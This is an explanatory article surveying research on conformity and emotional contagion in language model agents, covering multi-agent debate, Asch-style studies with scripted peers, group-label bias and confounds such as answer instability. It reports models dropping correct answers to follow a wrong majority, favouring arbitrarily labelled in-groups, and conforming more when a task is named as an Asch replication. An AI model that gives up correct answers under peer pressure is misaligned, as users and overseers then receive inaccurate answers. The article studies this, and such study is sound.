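# Peer conformity and emotional contagion among language model agents

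## What do conformity and emotional contagion mean for language model agents?

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. An agent is a language model set up to act or converse over several steps, with its own instructions and text history. When several agents work on one task or post on one forum, each reads what the others have written, which can change what it writes. Researchers call it conformity when an agent drops its answer for the one most of the others gave, and emotional contagion when the tone of one message, such as alarm or cheerfulness, turns up in the next agent's reply. Both terms come from social psychology, where researchers had studied the same patterns in people for decades. The terms fit agents only partly, because a person in a group has a reputation to protect and remembers the meeting afterwards, and neither is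 true of a typical agent.

### How peers reach an agent

A language model takes in one stretch of text and produces more text. Anything that affects an agent's reply must be in that input, including its instructions, the question, its own earlier replies, and messages from its peers (other agents whose messages it can read). Software collects the peers' messages and pastes them into the input, usually under a line explaining where they come from.

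Experimenters can fake peers very easily. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave a model a question together with seven answers from supposed fellow participants, all naming the same wrong option. These peers were scripted, meaning that the experimenters wrote their messages in advance. The experimenters could also change who the peers were by changing a few words. One sentence in the model's instructions assigned it to "Group Blue", and a label beside each answer put that peer in Group Blue or Group Green. They counted a reply as conforming only if the model switched from the answer it gave when asked alone to the wrong option the peers had endorsed, which excluded random slips to other options.

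A language model usually retains nothing from a session after it ends, because its weights, the numbers set during training, do not change during a conversation. If an agent refers to last week's discussion, it can do so because software saved notes and added them to the new session. Peers therefore influence a model only while their words, or notes about them, are in its input. In a new session without either, the model will answer the same question as if the discussion had not happened.

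### Multi-agent debate

Some systems make agents read one another on purpose. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Several copies of a model answer the same question separately.
2. Software gathers the other agents' answers, with their reasoning, into a message for each agent and asks it for an updated answer.
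3. The second step repeats with the new answers, for as many rounds as the experimenter wants.

Most of their tests used three agents and two rounds, all on a version of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues had earlier used the name "debate" for a proposal in which agents argue and humans assess the arguments. In these tests, the agents write for each other, with no human judge.

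One of their examples is a puzzle about a cube. Each face has a positive integer, each corner has the product of the three faces that meet there, and the corner numbers add up to 1001. The task is to find the sum of the face numbers. In the first round, the three agents answered 18, 1001 and 31. The right answer is 31, because the corner total equals the three sums of opposite faces multiplied together, and 1001 is 7 × 11 × 13, so the faces add up to 7 + 11 + 13. In the second round, all three answered 31.

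Two agents flipped, meaning that they changed their answers between two rounds, for whatever reason. Conformity is a narrower term for changing an answer to match peers because of what they said. The third agent's working may have persuaded the other two, or they might have reached 31 on a second attempt even without peers. It is impossible to tell which from the answers alone, and the same is true of any debate in which the answers converge.

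Du and colleagues found that language model agents debating a question almost always came to agree, although nothing in the procedure guaranteed it. They described the models as rather "agreeable", perhaps because of the training that teaches models to follow instructions and satisfy human raters. Agents that received the others' opinions "as additional advice" took longer to agree than agents whose prompt asked for an update based on those opinions, and they ended with better answers. When every copy of the model gave the same answer at first, it was very hard to persuade one to change it, but on uncertain facts the agents switched quickly. In long debates, the models mostly responded to the latest messages. Du and colleagues reported that debate raised accuracy on all six of their tasks, but some groups settled on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it.

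### Asch's line experiments

Experiments with scripted peers descend from a series that the psychologist Solomon Asch ran in the early 1950s and described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955). Seven to nine male college students sat in a classroom and looked at two cards. One card showed a single line, and the other showed three lines, one that matched it and two that differed from it by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. Each student called out the number of the matching line. All but one of the students were actors, and on 12 of the 18 trials, the critical ones, the actors all gave the same wrong answer.

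Asch's fuller account, *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), shows how mild the pressure was. The subject sat next to last, so he heard nearly everyone else answer before him, but the actors had instructions not to argue with him, look directly at him or feign surprise at his answers.

People who match lines by length make mistakes less than 1% of the time when they are alone. When 123 subjects each faced a majority that unanimously gave the wrong answer, 36.8% of their answers matched the majority's. Subjects varied widely, with about a quarter never giving in and some giving in nearly every time. Errors rose from 3.6% with one opponent to 13.6% with two and 31.8% with three, but fifteen opponents produced no more errors than three.

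In Asch's experiments, one ally changed subjects' error rate far more than a dozen extra opponents did, though his reports differ on how much. The commonly cited error rate with an ally is about 5%. Adetula, Adetula and colleagues give that figure in *Conformity*, an open textbook chapter, and Soffer and colleagues cite Asch's first report, from 1951, for a fall from roughly 32% to 5.5%. In Asch's 1955 article, a truthful partner cut errors to a quarter of their usual level, which would be nearer 9% if the usual level was 36.8%. The drop is large in both reports, and the ally did not have to be right. When the lone dissenter chose a line even worse than the majority's, subjects' errors fell to 9%. When a truthful partner joined the majority after six trials, errors rose to about the same level as for subjects who had never had a partner.

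Asch's basic result has held up. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Bern and found an error rate of 33%, or 25% when they paid for correct answers. They also cite a pooled analysis of 44 strict replications, with an average of 25%. The human benchmark is therefore an error rate between a quarter and a little over a third, on a task that people get right almost every time when alone. Most critical answers in Asch's experiments were still independent, which *Manufacturing Pessimism* argues the usual retelling plays down. A model that keeps its answer two times out of three against a unanimous wrong majority conforms about as often as Asch's students did.

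### Reasons for following, and belief afterwards

Asch interviewed his subjects, and those who had yielded to the majority gave very different accounts. Some had quickly concluded that they were wrong and the others were right. Some suspected that the others were just following the first speaker or had fallen for an optical illusion, but went along anyway.

In the same year as Asch's article, Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, named two kinds of influence that such accounts mix together. Informational influence is the pull to accept what others say "as evidence about reality", since they may know something. Normative influence is the pull to fit in by meeting others' expectations. The two usually occur together, but people can repeat a group's view without believing it, or learn a fact from an opponent they have no wish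 to please.

To separate them, Deutsch and Gerard ran a modified version of Asch's task on 101 students. Some students faced three actors in person. Others sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, while lights on a panel showed what they took to be other students' choices. Over two runs of the task, students made an average of 7.08 errors face to face and 5.92 behind partitions. The partitions reduced the effect without eliminating it, which suggests that fear of looking odd was not the only cause. Some students had not understood that their answers were anonymous, so the true reduction may be larger. Social stakes increased errors. When the experimenters promised theatre tickets to the groups with the fewest errors, students behind partitions averaged 12.47 errors, more than twice as many as without the prize. Students conformed less when they wrote down their own judgment before learning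 the others', which cut average errors in the face-to-face condition from 7.08 to 1.67.

The last result has a parallel in debate, where each agent also commits to an answer before it reads anyone else's. But commitment may not work the same way in agents, because Deutsch and Gerard attribute its effect on people to self-esteem and the discomfort of going against oneself.

Informational influence applies fairly easily to agents because a peer's answer is evidence, though weaker than it looks when the peer is a copy of the same model and prone to the same mistakes. Normative influence is harder to apply, since an agent in a one-off test has no standing in the group to lose. But models learn from text in which people constantly defer to one another, and much of their later training rewards replies that please people, so a model could reproduce the pattern of fitting in without the motive. The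 two terms are therefore best used to describe what a shift in an agent's answer depends on. The influence looks informational if agents follow reliable peers more than unreliable ones, but if a meaningless colour label changes how far they follow a peer, information cannot be the reason.

People who give in to a group may not change their minds. Kelman (1953), in *Attitude Change as a Function of Response Restriction*, pointed to people who conform outwardly to their group's norms without really accepting them. Compliance changes what a person says, while acceptance changes what they believe. OpenTextBC's textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* links normative influence mostly with compliance and informational influence with acceptance, though people who start by complying sometimes talk themselves into believing.

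The standard way to check whether a person has accepted a group's view or is only complying with it is to ask again in private. In the 1930s, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif asked people to judge the movement of a point of light in a dark room. The light was still but seemed to move. People who judged it in a group drifted towards a common estimate and kept to it when Sherif later tested them alone, which showed that they had accepted it. This check fails with an agent because removing the group means removing the peers' messages from the input, and the model then returns to its original state whether it had accepted their view or only complied. To separate compliance from acceptance in a model, researchers have to look inside it for signs of its first answer while the peers' messages are still in the input.

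### Emotion in text

The psychologists Elaine Hatfield, John Cacioppo and Richard Rapson gave the standard definition of emotional contagion in the early 1990s. They described it as a tendency to automatically mimic and synchronize with another person's facial expressions, voice, posture and movements, and as a result to converge with that person emotionally. For example, one person frowns, the other frowns back without noticing, and the frown helps bring on the mood.

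Agents that exchange text have no faces to copy, so emotional contagion between them means only that one agent's expressed emotion causes another to express a similar emotion. Causation is hard to show. Two messages about a bereavement will both sound sad because of their subject, so a sad reply to a sad post is weak evidence that the post's tone influenced the reply.

Researchers can measure an agent's affect, meaning its emotional tone, in several ways. The simplest is to have a classifier, often another language model, label each message with an emotion such as joy or anger. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a small OpenAI model this way to sort forum messages by emotion and flag conflict. A classifier can mistake sarcasm for cheerfulness, or a grim topic for a grim mood. Another method is to ask the agent to rate its own state, such as its anxiety on a scale from one to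 ten, or to give it a questionnaire designed for people. The answer is also generated text, and it can change with the wording of the question. A third method uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing each word. Researchers look for a pattern in the activations that separates, say, fearful text from neutral text, then check how strongly it appears after the agent has read a peer's message. All three methods measure emotion that a model expresses or represents. They do not test whether the model feels anything, which is an open question.

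### Moltbook

Most of the evidence on agents comes from designed experiments, but since January 2026 people have also been able to watch them on Moltbook, a public forum modelled on Reddit. Its members are AI agents, which write posts, comment, vote and form topic communities called "submolts", while humans may only observe. Human owners give the agents their instructions and connect them to the site. Feng and colleagues assembled data from the forum's first month, covering 148,335 agents, more than a million posts and about 3.2 million comments. Only 38.7% of the agents had a public description of their persona. Observers can see each message's author, time and votes, and which message it answers, so they can follow chains of replies. Long chains are scarce, since about two thirds of the posts drew no comments. More than half of the posts were also fixed-format commands for trading a token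 native to the forum, which express no mood. Observers can't see the owners' private instructions, so they can't tell whether an agent that writes an anguished post picked up the tone from its peers or was following its owner's instructions.

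## How often do models adopt a wrong answer given by their peers?

In published experiments, models adopt their peers' wrong answer on anywhere from under 10% to over 95% of the questions they answer correctly alone. The models, the questions and the definitions of conformity vary widely between experiments. Nearly all the experiments below use scripted peers, so only the model being tested can change its answer.

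### Early tests on question answering

In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3, Mistral, Qwen2 and Gemma-2. They first asked each model factual questions with no peers present and kept the questions it answered correctly. They then asked each of those questions again in a dialogue where one to nine participants gave the same wrong answer before the model answered. In one example, a model that had correctly named Peterhouse as Cambridge's oldest college switched to King's College after the other participants gave that answer.

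As the number of peers grew, Llama-3 more often gave the same wrong answer as the majority on exam questions, common-sense questions and counting problems. When the peers gave a random mix of wrong answers instead, its accuracy on the exam questions barely changed. The drop in accuracy therefore came from the peers' agreement, since a longer prompt full of errors was not enough to cause it.

Models also tended to conform more when they were less certain. Across the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, Llama-3's accuracy and conformity had a correlation of -0.777. Models also put a lower probability on their own answers, when asked alone, for questions on which they conformed at least once. Informational influence would produce this pattern, since a peer's answer is more useful to someone who is unsure. The effect of tone is harder to explain by informational influence. Confident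 phrasing ("I am sure it is Kings") raised conformity in all four models, but hesitant phrasing lowered it in Gemma-2 and Llama-3 and raised it in Mistral and Qwen2.

Zhu and colleagues also compared each model with its base version, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The base versions conformed more, which is some evidence against the idea that models follow their peers mainly because later training taught them to please.

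### BenchForm

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built BenchForm, a set of 3,299 multiple-choice questions that mostly require reasoning. They tested 11 models from the GPT, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families under five protocols, four of which add six scripted peers who answer before the model does:

- **Raw:** the model answers alone.
- **Correct Guidance:** the peers all give the right answer.
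- **Wrong Guidance:** the peers all give the same wrong answer.
- **Trust:** the peers answer correctly in earlier rounds of discussion, then all give a wrong answer in the last.
- **Doubt:** the peers answer wrongly in the earlier rounds, then all give the right answer in the last.

Nobody tells the model which answers were right. The conformity rate for a misleading protocol P is

CR(P) = (questions right under Raw and wrong under P) / (questions right under Raw).

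For Correct Guidance, Weng and colleagues reversed the definition to measure the share of questions the model got wrong under Raw but then got right. Their independence rate is the share of questions the model got right under Raw that it also got right under both Trust and Doubt.

The conformity rate counts every new error, whether or not it matches the peers' answer. Some of these errors would have appeared without peers, a problem that *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) examines. The Doubt figures are even harder to interpret because the peers' final answer under Doubt is correct. A model that errs has therefore moved away from its peers, which is closer to distrust than to conformity.

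The table gives conformity rates in percent for seven of the models. The number in each name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Correct Guidance | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 98.7 | 95.3 | 79.4 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2-72B | 56.1 | 28.9 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 70.9 | 61.1 | 54.6 | 70.7 |
| Llama3-70B | 35.9 | 14.7 | 44.4 | 69.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 32.3 | 35.3 | 31.5 | 91.2 |
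| Llama3.1-70B | 12.0 | 9.2 | 15.6 | 73.5 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 29.0 | 10.0 | 15.3 | 43.2 |

GPT-4o and Llama3-70B conformed more often under Trust, where the peers had a good record, than under Wrong Guidance. GPT-4o's conformity rate rose from 24.4% to 37.9%, and Llama3-70B's tripled. More earlier rounds with the peers also increased conformity. Llama3-70B's rate under Trust was 33.9% with one earlier round and 44.4% with five, while its independence rate fell from 35.1% to 28.6%.

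Changing the size of the majority had a larger effect than changing the number of rounds. When three of the six peers dissented, Llama3-70B's Doubt rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6%, and much of the drop came with the first dissenter. By contrast, Qwen2-72B's Trust rate rose from about 30% to 39.9% when one of the six peers dissented.

Six of the seven models in the table changed a larger share of their wrong answers when peers were right than of their right answers when peers were wrong. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite conclusion of *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026), which used a mixed group of peers as its baseline. Relative to that baseline, unanimous wrong peers raised harmful changes much more than unanimous right peers raised helpful ones. But a model tends to be unsure about the questions it gets wrong alone, so it may change many of those answers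 whatever its peers say. Some of those changes would also occur with the mixed group, and Qu and colleagues subtracted them.

Weng and colleagues also asked two models to explain answers on which they had conformed. Llama3-70B acknowledged the peers' influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B did so in 7 of 260. These explanations are poor evidence of what happened, since they are also generated text. The conformity rates can't show whether a model still represents its first answer internally.

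### Visual versions of Asch's task

The closest equivalent of Asch's line task for models comes from Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, who tested 12 open models that accept images, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Ovis and Mistral families. Each image showed a reference and two options, A and B. The model had to pick the line of the same length, the square of the same colour or the box with the same number of dots. Bellina and colleagues kept only images on which the model put all its probability on the right option when alone. (Two of the smaller Qwen models could not manage this for lines and dots, and took part only in the colour task.)

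They then added a list of wrong replies from other participants and told the model to answer with a single letter. They measured conformity as the probability that the model assigned to the wrong letter, which they could read directly instead of counting answers.

**Group size.** In most models, the probability of a wrong answer kept rising as the number of peer replies increased to ten, and in some it came close to 1. A few of the larger models levelled off after three or four peers, as people do. Bellina and colleagues report that people level off at 30–40% errors. The most compliant models made far more errors than that, on images they had judged perfectly when alone. Qwen2.5 32B, the model they examined most closely, had almost the same error curve for lines, colours and dots.

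**Unanimity.** When a fifth of the replies were correct, Qwen2.5 32B conformed markedly less. When half were correct, the effect almost vanished.

**Difficulty.** The experimenters made the colour task harder by bringing the two colours closer together, using ten levels of difficulty with 50 images each. They plotted the probability of a wrong answer against group size and measured conformity as the area under the curve. Qwen2.5 32B conformed more as the task got harder, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between difficulty and conformity. The model had answered even the hardest of these images correctly when alone, so a perfect score can hide differences that appear only when peers disagree.

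In Bellina and colleagues' regression across all the models, confidence had no separate effect (p = 0.46). This seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues, but the two studies measured confidence differently. Bellina and colleagues used the raw score that a model gave the right option, which is a poor measure of confidence unless it is compared with the other option's score. They had also removed every image that the model was visibly unsure about.

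Models conformed more to replies labeled as coming from "scientists", "policemen" or "judges" than to those from plain "participants", and less to those from "kids" or "chatbots". High-status labels raised conformity by about 15% on average, though models varied. Replies described as distant in space or time lost up to about 30% of their effect.

Following scientists more than children could be a sensible use of information, although matching two colours takes little expertise. Other results fit that explanation less well. Most models conformed more when the prompt said that other participants would see their answer than when it said the answer would be private. Bellina and colleagues tried 100 wordings of each statement, so one odd phrase can't explain the difference. Models also conformed more to peers who shared their assigned nationality, ethnicity or arbitrary group letter, with differences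 of nearly 60% in some cases.

### Why each added peer counts for less

Bellina and colleagues interpreted their results through social impact theory, which holds that influence depends on how many people exert it, how much status they have and how close they are. Bibb Latané (1979), the psychologist behind the theory, proposed that the effect of numbers follows a power law with an exponent below 1, so that each person adds less than the one before. In symbols,

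I = sN^t, with t < 1,

where I is the impact, N is the number of people, s is the impact of one person in that situation, and t sets how quickly the returns shrink. The Nth person adds s(N^t − (N−1)^t).

If s = 1 and t = 0.5, impact is the square root of the number of peers. One peer has an impact of 1. The second adds 0.41, the third 0.32, the fifth 0.24 and the tenth 0.16. Four peers therefore have twice the impact of one, and nine have three times the impact.

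Asch's figures fit this law badly. The third opponent raised his subjects' error rate by more than the second had, and further opponents added nothing. Under a square-root law, fifteen opponents would have more than twice the impact of three. Error rates need not rise in proportion to impact, however, since a person may need a certain amount of pressure before giving in at all. The models whose errors kept rising up to ten peers seem to fit the law better than Asch's students did, at least in that their errors did not level off early.

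### Labels on the majority and the dissenter

In September 2026, Soffer and colleagues looked more closely at who the peers are. They tested 12 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on nine tasks, including exam questions, logic puzzles and a text version of Asch's line-comparison task. When the seven scripted peers had no group labels, the models adopted their wrong answer 13.3% of the time, well below the rate for Asch's students.

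They then labeled the model and its peers as Blue or Green, as AI or human, or by model family. In the family test, they told a Llama model, for example, that it was a Llama model and that its peers were either Llama or GPT models. No GPT model took part, and only the label changed. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the wrong majority. In the last two columns, one of the seven peers gives the right answer and has the other group's label.

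| Label | Own-group majority | Other-group majority | Own-group majority, other-group dissenter | Other-group majority, own-group dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue or Green | 16.4 | 4.2 | 22.5 | 2.2 |
| AI or human | 17.4 | 11.8 | 20.0 | 10.2 |
| Model family | 16.4 | 6.9 | 21.6 | 3.2 |

Models clearly discounted a majority from another family. It was less clear that they gave in more often to their own family. Ten of the 12 models did, but the average increase was statistically significant only when Soffer and colleagues left out the smallest Llama, which gave in 40.8% of the time without labels and less often with any label. The meaningless colours affected the models at least as much as the real difference between model families.

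A similar experiment on people, by Dominic Abrams and colleagues in 1990, produced much larger effects. Conformity was 32% with no group labels, 58% with an in-group majority and 8% with an out-group majority.

A truthful dissenter reduced conformity among Asch's students but, on average, not among the models. When Soffer and colleagues added one correct peer without any labels, average conformity barely changed, going from 13.3% to 14.1%. A dissenter from the same group as the majority made no difference either. When the majority came from the model's own group, a dissenter from the other group increased conformity. For example, a Llama model was more likely to follow six Llama peers who were wrong when a supposed GPT model gave the right answer.

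The average combines two patterns that differ by model size. Among the four models with at least 27 billion parameters, conformity fell from 7.1% with no dissenter to 6.0% with one, 4.3% with two and 1.3% with three. Among the two smallest models, it rose from 27.8% to 29.2% with one dissenter and was still 15.2% with three. It dropped to 3.5% only with four dissenters, when right answers outnumbered wrong ones, so the small models behaved as if they were following the majority.

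This split partly explains why a few correct replies helped so much in the study by Bellina and colleagues, which tested the effect on a model with 32 billion parameters. The split does not explain why a dissenter made Qwen2-72B conform more in BenchForm. An ally's effect on a model is still much less predictable than on a person.

### Contested political questions

Political questions often have no correct answer for a model to abandon. In *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 debates on basic income, immigration, the death penalty, elite education and the gender wage gap. Live models from the GPT, Claude and Qwen families, rather than scripted peers, argued for or against a proposition. A GPT-4o agent instructed to stay neutral chose the most persuasive speaker after each of three turns. Choi and colleagues also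 use the term "conformity rate", but define it as the share of turns in which the neutral agent sided with the proponents.

When two larger models argued for the proposition and one argued against it, the neutral agent sided with the proponents in 63.5% of turns. When one argued for it and two argued against it, the neutral agent sided with the proponent in 39.4% of turns. With smaller models, the figures were 72.1% and 42.2%. Choi and colleagues concluded that the neutral agent conformed to the majority.

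But a neutral agent that picked one of the three speakers at random would side with the pair two thirds of the time. The pair won slightly less often than that, in about 63.5% of turns averaged over the four conditions. The result may therefore show only that two speakers have two chances to make the best argument. Choi and colleagues also found that conformity rose further at ratios of four to one and eight to one, but random choice would also favor the larger group more often at those ratios.

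The finding about model size is stronger. One larger model arguing against two smaller ones won 66.3% of turns as the proponent and 57.8% as the opponent, compared with the third it would have won if speakers were chosen at random. The neutral agent seems to have responded more to the quality of the arguments than to the number of agents making them.

The scripted dialogues of Zhu and colleagues are better evidence of conformity on opinions, because the peers state a position without arguing for it. Llama-3 moved towards whatever stance the peers shared on two sets of opinion questions, much as it did on factual questions.

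### Larger and newer models

Within each family in BenchForm, the smallest model followed wrong peers far more often than the larger ones. The rate under Wrong Guidance fell from 95.3% to 28.9% in Qwen2, from 61.1% to 14.7% in Llama3 and from 35.3% to about 10% in Llama3.1. The newer Llama3.1 models also followed wrong peers less often than Llama3 models of the same size. But under Doubt, they rejected correct answers from previously unreliable peers more often than the Llama3 models did, so part of their apparent independence may be a general resistance to peers.

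Larger models seem to conform less mainly because they find more questions easy. Soffer and colleagues found that size strongly predicted how many questions a model solved alone but did not significantly predict average conformity when models answered without reasoning. When the models reasoned first, average conformity halved to 6.7%, and larger models conformed significantly less. Bellina and colleagues likewise found that larger models resisted better on simple images but remained vulnerable near the limit of their ability.

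All these models are well behind the best ones of late 2026. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six current models in October: GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon from Google. The models had to fill in the blank in each of ten sentences, such as one about a student's feeling of ______ on seeing trigonometry problems in an exam.

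Rajasekaran and Vasileiou first had each model fill each blank 100 times without options, to find which words it favoured. They then paired its favourite either with another word it often used, or with a word it had never used that was near, moderately close or far in meaning. The model chose between the two words in a multiple-choice question, 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all picked the less favoured one. The researchers measured how much more often the model chose that word after reading the others' answers.

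With ten peers, the models' choices shifted by an average of 49 percentage points towards another word they often used, 30 towards a near synonym, 24 towards a moderately close word and 0 towards a word far in meaning. The shift towards another often-used word ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On the trigonometry sentence, GPT-6 Sol always chose "dread" over "anxiety" when alone, but chose "anxiety" 96% of the time after five peers had. It never chose "excitement", regardless of the number of peers.

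The effect of group size levelled off early. For pairs of commonly used words, one peer moved the average by 22 points, and ten moved it by 49. A power law like Latané's, fitted to those two shifts, has an exponent of about 0.35 and predicts a shift of about 39 points with five peers. The actual shift with five was within 3 points of the shift with ten, so the effect rose faster than Latané's law at first and then flattened, as it did in Asch's experiments.

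These results don't show that frontier models adopt wrong facts. "Anxiety" is a good answer, and a model with no strong preference loses nothing by agreeing with the group. The words far in meaning are this experiment's closest equivalent to Asch's wrong lines, and they produced a significant rise in only 3 of 180 questions. That is encouraging, but the experiment tested only ten vocabulary items and no hard reasoning problems, where the older models were most vulnerable. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could still lead a model to a distant answer through a series of small, plausible steps, each backed by a few agents, but they did not test this.

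## How much of the shift is caused by the peers?

BenchForm's conformity rates include some errors that would have appeared without peers, because language models often change their answers when asked the same question again. A model may also recognize a famous psychology experiment in its input and play the part of the subject. Or it may follow its peers because they are more likely to be right than it is. In that case the peers cause the shift, but by supplying evidence, and a model that weighs evidence well would shift too.

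### Answers that change without peers

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues measured how often agents change their answers with no peers. Five copies of GPT-4o each answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. The copies disagreed on 1,048 questions, and 1,040 of those went on to a second round, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs.

Each agent then answered again in three separate calls, all starting from its own first answer. In one call it saw only that answer and a request to reconsider. In another it also saw the other four agents' answers, and in another it saw their reasoning as well. The strict conformity rate comes from comparing the first two calls:

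1. In 1,923 of the 5,200 pairs (37.0%), the agent changed its answer when it reconsidered alone. These pairs are unstable, so a change after reading peers proves nothing about the peers.
2. In the other 3,277 pairs, the agent kept its answer when alone.
3. In 960 of those 3,277 stable pairs, the agent switched to an answer that one of its peers had given once it could see the peers' answers. The strict conformity rate is 960 / 3,277, or 29.3%.

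The effect of the peers would have looked much larger without the call that left them out. Agents changed their answers in 2,436 pairs (46.9%) after seeing their peers' answers. In 1,342 of those pairs, they also changed when alone, though not always to the same answer. In another 134, they moved to an answer that no peer had given. The remaining 960 (39% of the changes) were strict conformity, meaning that the agent changed only when it saw its peers' answers and moved to one of them.

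Even 29.3% is an imperfect estimate, because it relies on a single call without peers. Hao and colleagues set GPT-4o's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, yet three identical calls on a set of graduate-level science questions still disagreed 22.4% of the time. Some "stable" agents would therefore have changed their answer on another solo attempt, and a few would have matched a peer's answer by chance. The estimate could also miss some peer influence, because the definition leaves out unstable agents and peers may have swayed some of them.

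The wording of the prompt also matters. On the same science questions, agents changed 8.8% of their answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider.

Models differ widely in how stable their answers are. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its disputed answers when it reconsidered alone, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed fewer (47.8%) after seeing its peers' answers, so peers can also make a model more likely to keep its first answer. Among the stable pairs, strict conformity was about 22% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 39% for Qwen3-Plus. A raw flip rate would have been badly misleading for Qwen3-Plus but only slightly misleading for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

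### Corrections, new errors and the group's answer

Of GPT-4o's 960 strict-conformity changes, 295 turned a right answer into a wrong one, 349 corrected a wrong answer, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. The net gain was 54 right answers. There was little room for a large gain, because 49% of the stable agents that started out wrong had no peer with the right answer to copy.

To compare harm and benefit fairly, Hao and colleagues looked only at initially wrong agents that had at least one correct peer, and adjusted for how many peers shared each agent's first answer. With these controls, 33% of the initially wrong agents adopted the right answer, and about 24% of the initially right agents adopted a wrong one. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* reports the opposite pattern, but it used scripted peers and a different baseline.

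The strongest evidence that peers cause the shift is a test of 250 agents that had started with a wrong answer and kept it when alone. Hao and colleagues showed each agent four versions of its peers' answers, which differed only in how many of the four peers were right.

| Correct peers out of four | Agents' accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

Instability can't produce this pattern, because the agent, the question and the first answer were the same in every version. The number of peers on each side clearly mattered, since a lone correct peer persuaded few agents when three others agreed on a wrong answer. But the agents did more than count peers. When two peers gave the right answer and two agreed on a wrong one, the agents reached 61.2% accuracy, while choosing between the pairs at random would have produced at most 50%.

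Reading the peers still did not improve the group's decision more than having each agent reconsider alone did. In the table below, the middle columns cover the 5,200 disputed pairs, and the last column covers a majority vote on all 4,900 questions.

| What the agents saw | Answers changed | Individual accuracy | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only (first answers) | – | 36.9% | 76.22% |
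| Their own first answer | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.35% |
| Peers' answers as well | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.18% |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.35% |

Compared with reconsidering alone, full debate turned 107 group answers from wrong to right and 107 from right to wrong, and used 57% more tokens. Individual accuracy rose but the accuracy of the group vote did not change, probably because many agents were joining a majority. An agent that joins a correct majority raises the average individual score, but that majority would have won the vote without it.

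The peers' reasoning persuaded some agents that had not changed their answers after seeing the peers' answers alone. In 487 pairs, the agent kept its answer when it was alone and when it saw only its peers' answers, but adopted a peer's answer after reading the reasoning. Of these changes, 146 were corrections and 166 were new errors.

### Where the changed answers land

Conformity also predicts that a model will switch to its peers' answer in particular, whereas instability alone could lead it to any other answer. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters against four scripted peers who all gave the same wrong answer. On average, the models switched to the peers' answer on 22.8% of the MMLU questions they had got right alone. The figure was 54.8% on GPQA,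 a set of hard science questions, and 71.0% on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts without offering options.

On the multiple-choice questions, a scrambling rule picked the peers' wrong option regardless of which wrong option the model was most likely to choose on its own. Each question has three wrong options, so if models had switched answers at random, about a third of the changes would have been to the peers' option. The actual share was 83.6% on MMLU and 89.4% on GPQA. On SimpleQA, when models abandoned their answer, they copied the peers' answer exactly 87.9% of the time.

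Lucky guesses inflate these rates, because a model is more likely to give up a correct answer that it only guessed. Hussain and Nielbo estimated that guesses made up roughly 12% of the correct answers at the average MMLU score and up to 57% on GPQA. They therefore looked separately at correct answers that a model had also kept when one peer gave a wrong answer, since these were less likely to be guesses. Four wrong peers still reversed 14.7% of these answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

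A cleaner solution is to measure the instability directly by repeating each question. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou did this in their frontier-model experiment, with enough repetitions to test every shift against sampling noise. In 31 of the 36 questions that paired two words a model favoured, the peers' word became significantly more common with at least one group size. It became significantly less common on only two questions in the whole experiment. In one of them, a model described a gallery as "deserted" instead of "empty" 43% of the time when alone, but only 2% of the time after ten participants had chosen "deserted".

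### Naming the Asch experiment

Models learn from text that includes many accounts of Asch's experiment and its result, so a model that gives in to a unanimous wrong majority might be imitating the experiment's subjects. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested this in September by running the same task with and without a label. Five scripted peers gave a wrong answer before the model's turn. The model's instructions described the task as a replication of the Asch conformity experiment in the labeled version and as a routine group task in the unlabeled one.

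Bose tested three open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Without the label, none conformed on the line task in 120 trials each. With the label, gpt-oss-120B conformed 83.3% of the time, while the Llama models still almost never did. Bose also replaced the lines with invented strings of symbols, a task that no textbook describes. On that task, gpt-oss-120B conformed 39.2% of the time with the label and never without it.

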